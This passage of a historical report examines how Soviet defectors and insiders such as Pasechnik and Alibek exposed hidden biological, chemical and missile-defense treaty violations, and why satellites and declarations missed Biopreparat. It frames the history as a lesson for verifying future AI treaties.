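# Defectors and insiders as sources on hidden Soviet weapons programs, and what their record implies for AI treaties

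## What had the Soviet Union promised, and how could others check?

The Soviet Union signed two arms control treaties in 1972, one banning biological weapons and one limiting missile defenses. From 1987 its leaders also made several commitments on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union broke both treaties, and it kept developing new chemical agents while its diplomats in Geneva negotiated a ban on them. Much of what outsiders know about this came from insiders, people who knew about a hidden program directly because they had worked in it or governed it.

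This report refers repeatedly to four people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described a large biological weapons program behind a civilian front. Ken Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and told its government what he knew. He had been a senior manager of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that hid much of that program. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a weapons institute in Moscow, stayed in Russia and told the press in 1991 and 1992 about secret work on new nerve agents. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet legislature in October 1989 that a giant radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk broke the missile defense treaty.

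These cases differ. American analysts had found the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite photographs six years before Shevardnadze spoke. He was also a minister making an authorized statement, at no risk of arrest. The claim that insiders were the main source on Soviet cheating may be true of biological weapons but not of the radar, so it needs testing case by case. The answer matters now because people proposing treaties on advanced AI also hope that insiders will report violations.

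### Biological weapons: a ban defined by purpose

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, and President Nixon renounced biological warfare that November. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to cover both chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, then worked out a joint text with the United States on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*.

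Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them. Whether work on an agent is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine against it, but growing the same bacterium in the same fermenter to make a weapon is a violation. The quantity is a clue to the purpose, but someone has to get inside the building to measure it.

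The convention gave no country the right to inspect another's facilities. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the US-Soviet text dropped both, according to Leitenberg's written testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Countries had only a duty to consult (Article V) and a right to complain to the UN Security Council (Article VI). A complaint had to include "all possible evidence", which the accuser had to find by its own means, and the Soviet Union held a veto in the Council. France abstained when the General Assembly commended the text in 1971, partly because its delegate thought the controls inadequate.

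In 1986 the members agreed on a partial remedy, confidence-building declarations, which are yearly reports that each government writes about itself. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists what they originally covered: high-security laboratories and others specializing in work directly related to the convention, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. The first reports were due by October 15, 1987. A UN department forwarded them to the other members as received, so a false report would reach them unchanged. Members added a declaration of past offensive programs only in September 1991. The next yearly deadline was in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it never had to make that declaration.

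### Early-warning radars: a rule about place and direction

Outsiders could far more easily judge compliance with the ABM Treaty, the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defenses. It barred each side from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles but allowed it two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one.

Both sides wanted powerful radars to warn of an attack, but a powerful radar deep inside a country could also help to direct interceptors. Article VI of the ABM Treaty (1972), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, therefore allows each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The Federation of American Scientists explains that radars in that position do not effectively help to defend points in the interior.

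A radar's purpose could still matter, because one of the agreed statements that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the treaty exempts large radars that track objects in space. Soviet diplomats later invoked this exemption for the Krasnoyarsk radar. But whatever its purpose, the radar stood about 800 kilometers from the nearest border, according to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

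The treaty also set out how each side could check the other's compliance. Under Article XII, each would use its "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, signal interception and other remote sensors operated from outside the other's territory. Neither side was to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. This was the first treaty to forbid such interference, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met to discuss doubts about compliance.

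### Chemical weapons: promises in installments

For chemical weapons, it matters a great deal which promise was in force at the time. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but allowed states to make and store them.

On April 10, 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev announced in Prague that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons. Four days later his ambassador in Geneva, Yuri Nazarkin, presented the statement to other governments. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Nazarkin said that the Soviet Union had ceased production, kept no chemical weapons abroad and had begun building a plant to destroy its stocks. This was a political declaration that did not provide for inspections, and Nazarkin did not mention research on new agents.

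That October the Soviet military showed foreign visitors its chemical weapons and told them there were no other types. Western experts thought that several agents were missing. One said, in the press report *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* (Papers Past), that if the display was complete, the Russians had made no advance in toxicity research in 30 years. The expert's suspicion turned out to be justified, but the remark was not proof at the time.

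In September 1989, Shevardnadze and US Secretary of State James Baker signed a memorandum in Wyoming on exchanging data and visits. The text is an annex to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics...* (1990). In Phase I, each government would declare its stocks, storage sites and production plants, and would choose which places the other side could visit. Neither had to declare the laboratories that had developed chemical weapons until Phase II, which also included inspections, some at places chosen by the inspecting side. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the two governments finished Phase I in February 1991 and exchanged the Phase II data only in June 1994. So when Mirzayanov went to the press,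 Moscow was not yet required to give Washington a list of its development laboratories.

The 1990 agreement itself went further. It would have required each side to stop production, cut its stocks to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002 and open its declared production plants to systematic inspection. All of this depended on the agreement's entry into force, which never happened.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on January 13, 1993 and took effect on April 29, 1997, imposed a full ban. It covers development as well as production, and it again defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that fit that use. The treaty text, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 1993), also requires each member to declare any laboratory or test site used since 1946 primarily to develop chemical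 weapons. Members accept routine inspection, and any member can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary by the body that administers the treaty, describes the principle behind challenge inspections as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

In 1991 and 1992, no treaty in force prohibited Moscow from developing a new nerve agent. Mirzayanov's disclosures therefore raised questions about whether Soviet and Russian statements were honest and whether the coming convention would cover the new agents, more than about whether Moscow had broken the law.

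### What each means of checking can observe

National technical means work best on things that are large, outdoors and slow to build. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* points out that a satellite camera needs good light, contrast and clear air. It also records only the outside of things, so analysts could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. A radar the size of Krasnoyarsk's is close to an ideal target because it takes years to build, it cannot move, and the direction of its face is visible from above.

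A weapons laboratory is among the hardest sites to identify from outside. In a 1993 paper for industry, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded that a chemical weapons plant generally looks the same from outside as an ordinary chemical plant, and that it can run on commercial equipment and on chemicals with ordinary uses. Biological work is even harder to identify, because a small amount of living material can grow into a large one. Intercepting signals can help reveal hidden work if people discuss it where others can listen and do not encrypt what they send. The Soviet military encrypted almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made it harder for the United States to verify a different treaty, SALT II.

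Declarations show only what a government has chosen to report. Even false ones have some value, because they commit the government to an account that later evidence can contradict. On-site inspection is the strongest way to check a given building, because inspectors can open doors, take samples, read records and question staff. But they have to know which building to inspect. Inspectors learn very little from visiting a site the host chose, and even a challenge inspection depends on the quality of the tip that sends them there.

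Human sources can supply that tip. They can also describe things that no sensor records, such as what a laboratory's work was for, who ordered it, and what the staff were supposed to say if foreigners came. But a source may lie, misremember or repeat gossip, and in a secret program each person sees only a small part. Their claims therefore need corroboration, which is support from evidence that does not depend on the person making the claim. States also cannot demand access to another state's insiders as they can demand an inspection. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, names the traditional elements of verification as national technical means, cooperative procedures and political judgment. Insiders' accounts enter mostly through political judgment, when officials decide how much weight to give a person's word.

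### Defectors, spies, whistleblowers and admissions

A defector is an insider who flees to another state and tells its government what he knows, as Pasechnik and Alibek did. Intelligence officers can question him for months and compare his answers with their files, but the public may hear nothing for years. His knowledge also stops on the day he leaves, and he has some reason to make it sound important because his new hosts decide how he will live.

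A recruited spy stays at his post and reports secretly to a foreign service. His handlers can ask him to get a document or check something again, which a defector can no longer do. None of the four men is known to have been a recruited spy.

Mirzayanov was a whistleblower, an insider who discloses wrongdoing to the public or an oversight body without authorization. Anyone can examine a public accusation, including the accused government, which can also put the accuser on trial, as Russia did with Mirzayanov.

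Shevardnadze's speech was an official admission, an authorized statement by a government that it broke a commitment. Governments seldom confess to violations they did not commit, so an admission is very good evidence that the violation happened. It is weaker evidence of how large the violation was, because the government chooses how much to concede. Governments may also admit violations under pressure. According to Leitenberg, the United States forced Boris Yeltsin to publicly admit the biological program in 1992.

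President Reagan had concluded that Moscow was cheating before any of the four told Washington so. His secret directive of early 1987, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, found that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty and that the Soviet Union had maintained an offensive biological weapons program in breach of the BWC. Both findings were right. But the directive also let stand an earlier finding, which many scientists came to reject, that the Soviet Union had used fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan. A reader in 1987 would have had trouble telling the sound biological charge from the doubtful one by how confidently each was worded.

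Washington lacked detail on the Soviet biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes a 2012 book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They rate American intelligence on the program as meager and often dubious in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. Some of that gap may reflect American secrecy, since an unknown number of CIA reports on the program remain classified.

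## What did Pasechnik and Alibek reveal about biological weapons?

By the late 1980s, British intelligence analysts already believed that the Soviet Union had a large secret biological weapons program. Christopher Davis, then on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that they knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail, especially about the weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, supplied a good deal of that detail from October 1989. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the whole organization, supplied much more from the autumn of 1992.

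### Pasechnik's defection

Pasechnik, born in Stalingrad in 1937, studied physics in Leningrad and went into polymer research. In the mid-1970s the Soviet authorities offered him his own institute there, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations. He had an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the best scientists, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. However, Pasechnik told Urban (1993), who wrote *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he had to fight the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and property, and that the institute's work did not really begin until 1980.

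Nobody told Pasechnik directly what the institute was for. He said he worked it out from top-secret documents he received as director. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) adds that he grew suspicious when biological warfare officers arrived to work there. At first he went along with the work because he thought the Americans were doing the same. When he could no longer believe that, he tried to turn the institute toward medicine. But the authorities would not let him test a possible cancer drug and used the compound in weapons research instead.

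Pasechnik told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" and because he wanted to help stop the program. He said he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty.

Alibek, who was his superior in Moscow, wondered afterward whether Pasechnik had defected for a more ordinary reason, a midlife crisis. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes a conversation in which Pasechnik, then 51, worried that he had not accomplished what he wanted and would soon have to retire. Both explanations could be true, but The New York Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001) reports that he began planning his escape in 1988, which fits a considered decision better than a sudden one.

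The authorities had never let Pasechnik travel abroad until a French equipment manufacturer gave him a reason to go and Alibek approved the trip. Near the end of it, he received a message from Moscow calling him back for a meeting. Early on the Friday he was due to fly, a colleague found him lying fully dressed on his hotel bed, apparently not having slept. Pasechnik hugged the man and used the Russian word for a final farewell. The colleague landed in Moscow the next day without Pasechnik, whose wife was waiting at the airport.

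Pasechnik went to the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). His wife and children eventually joined him there.

Published accounts disagree about where and when Pasechnik defected. Urban, who had interviewed him, wrote that he defected on a business trip to Britain. But The Times, The New York Times and Zilinskas put the approach in Paris, and Alibek, who had authorized the trip, remembered it as being to France. The New York Times dates Pasechnik's chance to travel to the summer of 1989. Alibek remembered the news reaching his office on a Monday toward the end of October, and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, also dates the defection to late October. The earlier date may be when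 the trip was being discussed, since Alibek said he first agreed to it about six months beforehand.

Zilinskas also writes that Pasechnik spent several years in a safe house answering questions. That is hard to reconcile with his later career, because he worked for ten years at a British government microbiology center and then founded a company before he died in November 2001. Davis, who took part in the debriefing, says it lasted a number of months.

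The public heard nothing for more than three years. Urban's interview appeared in *The Spectator* on January 23, 1993, and Urban noted that the British press had never printed Pasechnik's name before. Zilinskas, however, dates the first newspaper report naming Pasechnik to 1994.

### What he told the British

Analysts had argued about whether any Soviet program would be tactical, meant for the battlefield, or strategic, meant to decide a whole war by striking the enemy's homeland. Davis best remembers an early message about Pasechnik's first statements, which indicated that a large part of the program was strategic. He says his heart sank when he read it.

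Pasechnik's reasoning helps to explain the difference. He doubted that plague would be much use in a battle, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. He thought a plague attack on a city would kill about half its population and spread panic across the country. He also told Urban that Biopreparat's council had discussed giving biological agents to special forces or terrorists for use in undeclared wars, where a government could deny responsibility.

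He could also explain how the parts of the organization fitted together. His institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so it worked with harmless vaccine strains. Biopreparat's institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, handled the dangerous bacteria, another at Koltsovo in Siberia handled viruses, and field trials took place on an island in the Aral Sea. He said that in 1984 the council ordered all-out work on plague from the following year. A foreign visitor to any one of these places might have accepted that it did civilian research. As a director, he saw the orders and materials that passed between them, which were much harder to explain as civilian work.

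According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Urban puts Biopreparat alone at 25,000 employees and 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s.

One of Pasechnik's remarks also prompted the CIA to study what Soviet leaders had believed after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, according to CISSM (2013), a security studies center at the University of Maryland. During the study, officials rediscovered an American deception operation that had fed Moscow false information about US biological work until 1971, including the claim that a secret offensive program continued. CISSM found no trace of the operation in the available Politburo documents, so there is no evidence that it shaped Soviet policy.

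Western officials treated Pasechnik's information with caution at first, since few people in the West had heard of him. His former employers took it more seriously. Alibek recalls that they took some comfort from the fact that Pasechnik had not worked in weapons production, so much of what he could say about it would be hearsay. But he could still reveal the secret they most wanted to keep, which was Biopreparat's purpose.

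A few weeks after Pasechnik defected, a group from Biopreparat and the KGB decided to destroy everything at his institute connected with secret work and make the institute truly civilian. One official proposed killing Pasechnik, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion off. The decision to destroy the evidence shows a weakness of defectors as sources, because a government can start removing the evidence for what a defector says once it notices he has gone. Pasechnik's superiors noticed within days.

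### Alibek writes the denials

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was a Kazakh army doctor. He worked for years at provincial laboratories and ran a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan before moving to the Moscow headquarters of Biopreparat in 1987. A year later, at 38, he became its first deputy chief. Alibek (1999) testified to the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities.

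Alibek's job included misleading foreigners. From 1988 he was in charge of preparing Biopreparat's sites for possible inspection. He also sat on a Foreign Ministry commission that answered American complaints about treaty violations. The commission's weapons experts guided the wording of the answers, and he writes that every answer was a lie. The diplomats had not been officially told about the program but could guess. When Alibek told Nikita Smidovich, a young department chief, that a suspect plant made pesticides, Smidovich objected that he was not stupid.

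Pasechnik's information then led Washington and London to protest jointly. Biopreparat drafted most of the reply, which declared that the Soviet Union complied fully with the Biological Weapons Convention. Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who read it, told Alibek that he knew "none of what's written here is true", and signed it.

Alibek's dates for this episode are unreliable. He puts the protest toward the end of 1989 and the draft reply in February 1990. Hoffman, working from a Soviet official's notes of the meeting, dates the protest to May 14, 1990, and CISSM also places Karpov's remark after it. An error of several months is not surprising in a memoir published nine years later, but it is a reason to prefer the documents wherever they conflict with the memoir.

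### The visit to America

In December 1991 Alibek joined a 13-member Soviet delegation to four American sites. Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas had belonged to the US biological weapons program before 1969. The fourth site was a vaccine center in Pennsylvania. Biopreparat's employees had long heard that the Americans were still making biological weapons, and Alibek says he believed it when he set out.

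Before the trip, a military intelligence officer showed the delegates satellite photographs and pointed out suspicious buildings. One at Fort Detrick was round and looked like a test chamber. The delegates insisted on seeing it and found a pile of grayish powder inside, which their hosts said was salt for icy roads. A colonel tasted some and agreed that it was salt. At Pine Bluff, another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower. Alibek picked up a dusty notebook from the floor of a disused building and found entries from 1973.

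Alibek concluded that the American program had ended, and he told PBS Frontline, in *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, that he reported this when he got home. According to Alibek, the military general in charge had threatened to fire subordinates who found no evidence of an American program. Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, helped write a summary of the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved that the American program existed. Alibek resigned from the army in January 1992 and left Biopreparat the next month.

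Alibek presents the false summary as the last straw, and it may well have been, but he had other reasons too. He had already put a resignation letter in Kalinin's safe after the failed coup of August 1991. The Soviet Union had since dissolved, and as a Kazakh he was now a foreigner in Russia. He went to work for a Kazakh bank, noticed signs that someone was tapping his telephone, and turned down an offer from Kazakhstan's defense ministry to run what he took to be a new weapons program. Then a friend in the KGB let slip that he would never get permission to leave the country with his family.

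Through a business acquaintance, Alibek contacted Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official who had escorted the delegation. In September 1992, while he was in New York, American officials passed word to him that he should stay there because he might not be able to get out again if he went home. He refused to leave his wife and children behind, so he went back and flew out with them some weeks later. He has kept the details of the escape secret to protect the people who helped.

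For most of the following year, Alibek drove to an office in Virginia nearly every weekday to answer questions from officials of several agencies. One defense analyst told him they were interested only in what he knew, "not what you think could happen". Alibek thought this showed that they underestimated the danger. The rule was still sensible, because he knew Biopreparat's work firsthand but had to guess at Russia's future intentions.

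### Russia had already admitted it

Russia admitted to the program before Alibek defected, so his defection could not have forced the admission, though a common version of the story says it did. According to CISSM's chronology, Boris Yeltsin publicly disclosed the program after January 1992 and decreed an end to it on April 11. Alibek was still living in Moscow, and writes that he was overjoyed when a former colleague told him about the decree. Some months later, according to Urban, Russian officials gave the United Nations a declaration that named Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo as sites of the research. In September, Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain that acknowledged the violation. Alibek reached America about a month later.

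Pasechnik has the strongest claim of any defector to credit for the admission, because the CIA summary that American officials repeatedly gave to Soviet leaders came from his debriefings. Alibek's information mattered more to the next dispute, over whether Russia had stopped offensive work. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that after Alibek's defection, the American and British governments were certain enough that this work was continuing that they challenged Moscow about it as late as 1993.

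### How much each man could see

Pasechnik knew his own institute thoroughly and the others through the council, the documents he received and the work they exchanged. Alibek had run a production plant and then supervised all of Biopreparat, so he could describe from experience the manufacturing that Pasechnik knew only secondhand. He had also dealt with the bodies above Biopreparat: the army's Fifteenth Directorate, which ran the military side, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which set the plans. He recalled nearly 300 projects in the last five-year plan. His knowledge was also more recent, extending to early 1992, so he could describe how Biopreparat had responded to Pasechnik's defection and continued its research. Because he had helped produce the official denials, he could tell the Americans which statements in their files were false and who had prepared them.

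The two men's accounts agreed on the main points, that Biopreparat was a cover and that the program was offensive and very large. The accounts were not wholly independent, since both men had worked in the same organization and heard some of the same things from the same people. But Alibek was more senior and had access to other institutes' work, so he could confirm what Pasechnik had described.

Neither man saw much of the military side. Alibek told PBS Frontline that the army had stored about 20 tons each of plague and smallpox agent and had produced hundreds of tons of anthrax. He added that nobody had calculated an overall total and that some of the material had only been prepared for stockpiling. He knew even less about the plans for using it. In his memoir, colonels from the General Staff ask him how quickly Biopreparat could fill a certain missile but do not tell him which cities it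 would strike. Other specialists dispute his account of the missile plan, and Alibek knew only what officers chose to tell him about such plans.

This limit applies to nearly everything outsiders know. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions. They often learned about the military program from military scientists, who talked while they were working together or relaxing.

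Sources disagree about whether the military or Biopreparat had the larger part of the program. In 2006, Zilinskas called the military part larger and more important, but Alibek told Congress that Biopreparat had more than half of the program's people and facilities. Davis estimates at least 50,000 people in the Biopreparat system and another 15,000 at the Defense Ministry's sites. Alibek and Davis are probably right about staff numbers, though the army controlled the finished weapons and decided what they were for.

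### Less familiar witnesses

CISSM mentions another defector from Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, whom it does not name. By its account, this person defected before the Moscow talks of September 1992, which would be before Alibek did. According to Urban's article, the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to Moscow in August 1992 about work on plague that had gone further than anything Pasechnik had seen by 1989. Urban guessed that Western services had found newer sources inside Biopreparat. The unnamed defector may have been one of them, although nothing public confirms this.

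Sergei Popov, a laboratory scientist who had worked at both Koltsovo and Obolensk, also left Russia in the early 1990s and later described his research in interviews. He could speak about experiments that Pasechnik and Alibek knew mainly as administrators.

Igor Domaradsky, who had headed Biopreparat's research council, stayed in Russia and published a memoir there in 1995, four years before Alibek's book. An English version followed in 2003. Because he had not defected, he had less reason to tell a Western government what it wanted to hear. CISSM quotes him as saying, in effect, that only someone barely weaned could have failed to see what the work was for. This counts against colleagues who said they had never known they were working on weapons, though it does not contradict Pasechnik, who admitted that he had learned the purpose and claimed ignorance only of the treaty.

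All of these people whose employer is known came from Biopreparat, and no defector like Pasechnik has come from the Defense Ministry's own laboratories. According to Zilinskas, as of 2016 none of the officers and officials who ran the offensive program had spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive.

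## Why did satellites and declarations miss Biopreparat?

American intelligence detected part of the Soviet biological weapons program. Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists, reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that by the 1980s American analysts had listed at least seven military sites they believed belonged to it. They had also concluded from Soviet scientific journals that researchers were trying to genetically engineer pathogens. But they never established how large the program was or how much of it ran through nominally civilian institutes.

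The US Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) states without hedging that the Soviet Union was developing and producing biological weapons. It assigns the production sites to the Ministry of Defense, and its chapter on the program's organization covers only the army's Chemical Troops. Insiders later pointed to a different part of the army, the Fifteenth Directorate, and to Biopreparat.

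The booklet also accurately describes a large civilian microbiological industry that made animal feed, vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines, and it notes that Soviet leaders made biotechnology a top priority in 1974. But the same leaders had created Biopreparat a year earlier and nominally made it part of that industry.

### The island in the Aral Sea

Old German intelligence files first drew American attention to Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea. A former German officer named Hirsch used them in a 1951 report claiming that the Red Army had tested biological weapons there in the 1930s. American analysts then read whatever they could find on the region's fishing, weather, shipping and geology. Lexow and Hoptman wrote in *The Enigma of Soviet BW* (1965), an article the CIA kept secret until 1994, that some analysts probably came to know the area better than its inhabitants did. Yet the analysts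 learned almost nothing about the island itself.

In 1957 high-altitude photographs of the island showed more than 150 buildings in two groups, about two and a half miles apart. The northern group had barracks for some 1,400 people. The southern group stood inside a high wall, and rough tracks beyond the wall led to five spots, each with a tower and one or two small buildings. Analysts considered whether the island might be a missile site, a prison, a fish-processing works or a training camp for the secret police, and rejected each idea.

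The analysts would not call it a biological test site either. Such a site needs grids of measuring points, and the grids here looked small and poorly defined compared with those at the Soviet chemical proving ground and at American ranges. They saw no sophisticated landing strip. A smaller island called Konstantin, with about 35 buildings, lay three miles to the south, directly downwind. The analysts presumed that people lived there and that nobody would release live agents upwind of them. A second set of photographs in 1959 showed some new construction but no new clues, so the analysts could be certain only that the site was military.

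Vozrozhdeniye was in fact the Soviet military's main open-air test site for biological weapons. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes detectors mounted on poles a kilometer apart and an airport with regular flights to the mainland. It does not give installation dates for either, so the photographs may have been taken too early to show them. The wind blew south, away from the northern settlement where officers lived with their families, and Bozheyeva and colleagues think this probably influenced the site's design. The analysts had counted the wind as evidence against a test range, but it was one of the things that made the island suitable for one.

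Lexow and Hoptman's other two objections assumed that a Soviet biological range would resemble the ranges they already knew. They also concluded that a highly developed Soviet biological weapons program "should have surfaced" since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had. That argument is weak because biological work leaves far fewer traces than nuclear work. Twenty-nine years after the first photographs, the Defense Intelligence Agency still called the island a "candidate" test site.

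### The plant at Stepnogorsk

The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which Alibek ran before he moved to Moscow, was harder to recognize than Vozrozhdeniye, which at least looked military. Construction began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology works called Progress. By 1991 the plant had 25 buildings on about two square kilometers and a staff of around 800, according to Bozheyeva and colleagues. Progress supplied it with heat, electricity and some of its specialists, and gave it a civilian cover. The plant's real purpose was to produce anthrax weapons on a large scale if the country mobilized for total war.

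A satellite would have shown an industrial complex on the steppe with a rail spur. Part of the plant lay in bunkers with concrete walls two meters thick, which looked like small grassy hills from the outside. In Smithson's judgment, an analyst could have identified the bunkers, but nothing about the exterior of the other buildings revealed what they held. Bunkers next to a biotechnology plant are odd enough to justify asking what they are for, but armies keep many things in bunkers, so an analyst could not have determined their purpose from their presence alone.

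The plant never ran at full capacity because the war it was meant for never came, so there was also less activity to notice. Even a full view of the inside might not have proved a violation. The BWC does not ban building factories that could make biological weapons, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson points out in PBS Frontline's *Plague War*, and Soviet officials described such plants as standby facilities.

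Before anyone could study Stepnogorsk, they also had to pick it out in a country of more than eight million square miles. A secret interagency study, the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), counted more than 75 Soviet institutes and universities doing genetic engineering or related research. A hall full of fermenters did not stand out the way the giant radar near Krasnoyarsk did.

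Better cameras have not removed the difficulty. *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*, published by The Kyiv Independent in October 2024, relayed a *Washington Post* report of major construction at Sergiyev Posad-6, a military site near Moscow that had housed part of the Soviet program. The new buildings are clearly visible, but photographs of their exteriors can't establish whether they are for defensive research or for weapons.

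### A cover story with real products

Biopreparat's cover story, which Soviet officials called a "legend", was that it existed to modernize Soviet biotechnology, and some of its staff did that work. Many of its facilities made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export. Stepnogorsk worked on vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines. Davis estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

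The cover story worked because outsiders dealt only with Biopreparat's civilian side. Foreign customers received real products, and foreign scientists could read real papers. The cover story was contradicted by the fact that the Ministry of Defense paid for Biopreparat and a lieutenant general ran it, but satellite photographs could not show this.

Scientific journals had a similar weakness. Analysts looked for subjects on which Soviet scientists had stopped publishing, and for research that did not fit the country's public health needs. This can reveal what scientists can do and what interests them, but rarely who asked for the work. The CIA study cites a paper on antibiotic resistance in a dangerous bacterium, which a Moscow institute had openly published. By the study's own account, the researchers had used older techniques, not genetic engineering. The paper was evidence of skill, but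 an analyst who already suspected a weapons program would naturally read it as evidence of one. The Defense Intelligence Agency called peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable".

### What analysts expected, and why others doubted them

Davis, the British analyst who helped to debrief Pasechnik, largely blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the mistaken belief that only explosive power matters and that a country with nuclear missiles would therefore have no use for biological weapons. After Nixon's renunciation and the BWC, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and let experienced specialists retire or move to other work. Davis told PBS Frontline that younger officials then came to believe a myth that the Americans had abandoned biological weapons because they did not work. In 1979 a senior British official still described the threat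 as nebulous.

The belief had once been closer to the truth. US intelligence analysts judged in a 1969 estimate that Soviet officers were skeptical about biological weapons. Smithson cites the estimate as badly wrong, but she also writes that Soviet military leaders lost interest in these weapons in the late 1960s, as their nuclear forces grew. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov then persuaded the leadership that new biotechnology had changed what such weapons could do, and a secret decree started the modern program in 1971. Western analysts may have understood Soviet thinking fairly well just before it changed, but by the time it did, their governments were dismantling the offices that might have noticed.

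Davis's explanation fits Britain better than the United States, and policymakers better than analysts. He was himself one of the analysts whose warnings met with skepticism, so he had reason to blame the people who doubted him. The Reagan administration was loudly accusing Moscow of cheating by the mid-1980s, but a milder form of the assumption survived in Washington. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 1986 that Soviet scientists were improving their agents for use "on the tactical battlefield", and its key judgments did not mention the attacks on cities that alarmed Davis when Pasechnik described them.

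American analysts had damaged their own credibility. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said in a remark quoted by Smithson that the biological estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had too often gone beyond the evidence. The documents support his criticism. Both the 1985 study and the 1986 booklet treated the "yellow rain" charge, that the Soviets were involved in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia, as established fact. Many scientists came to reject that charge. The booklet also greatly overstated the amount of anthrax released at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

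The CIA study also suggested that Soviet scientists might have tested prototypes of new agents as early as 1981 and that some "could now be available for limited use". It based those dates largely on how long the research had been running and on the published literature. It admitted that no data firmly tied the new agents to the testing that analysts had observed. A skeptical official could see that some of these claims were weak but could not easily tell which ones to trust.

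### What Moscow declared

When the BWC entered into force in 1975, a Soviet diplomat said his country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited. From 1987 the Soviet Union also filed yearly confidence-building declarations, which were more detailed but described only defensive work.

The forms made this easy. They had no heading for factories, although a plant like Stepnogorsk also had a high-containment laboratory that should have been listed under the heading for such laboratories. A government could list a laboratory accurately and lie only about what its staff were doing. The treaty's wording also left room for this because, as *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out, Article I draws no line between offensive and defensive research.

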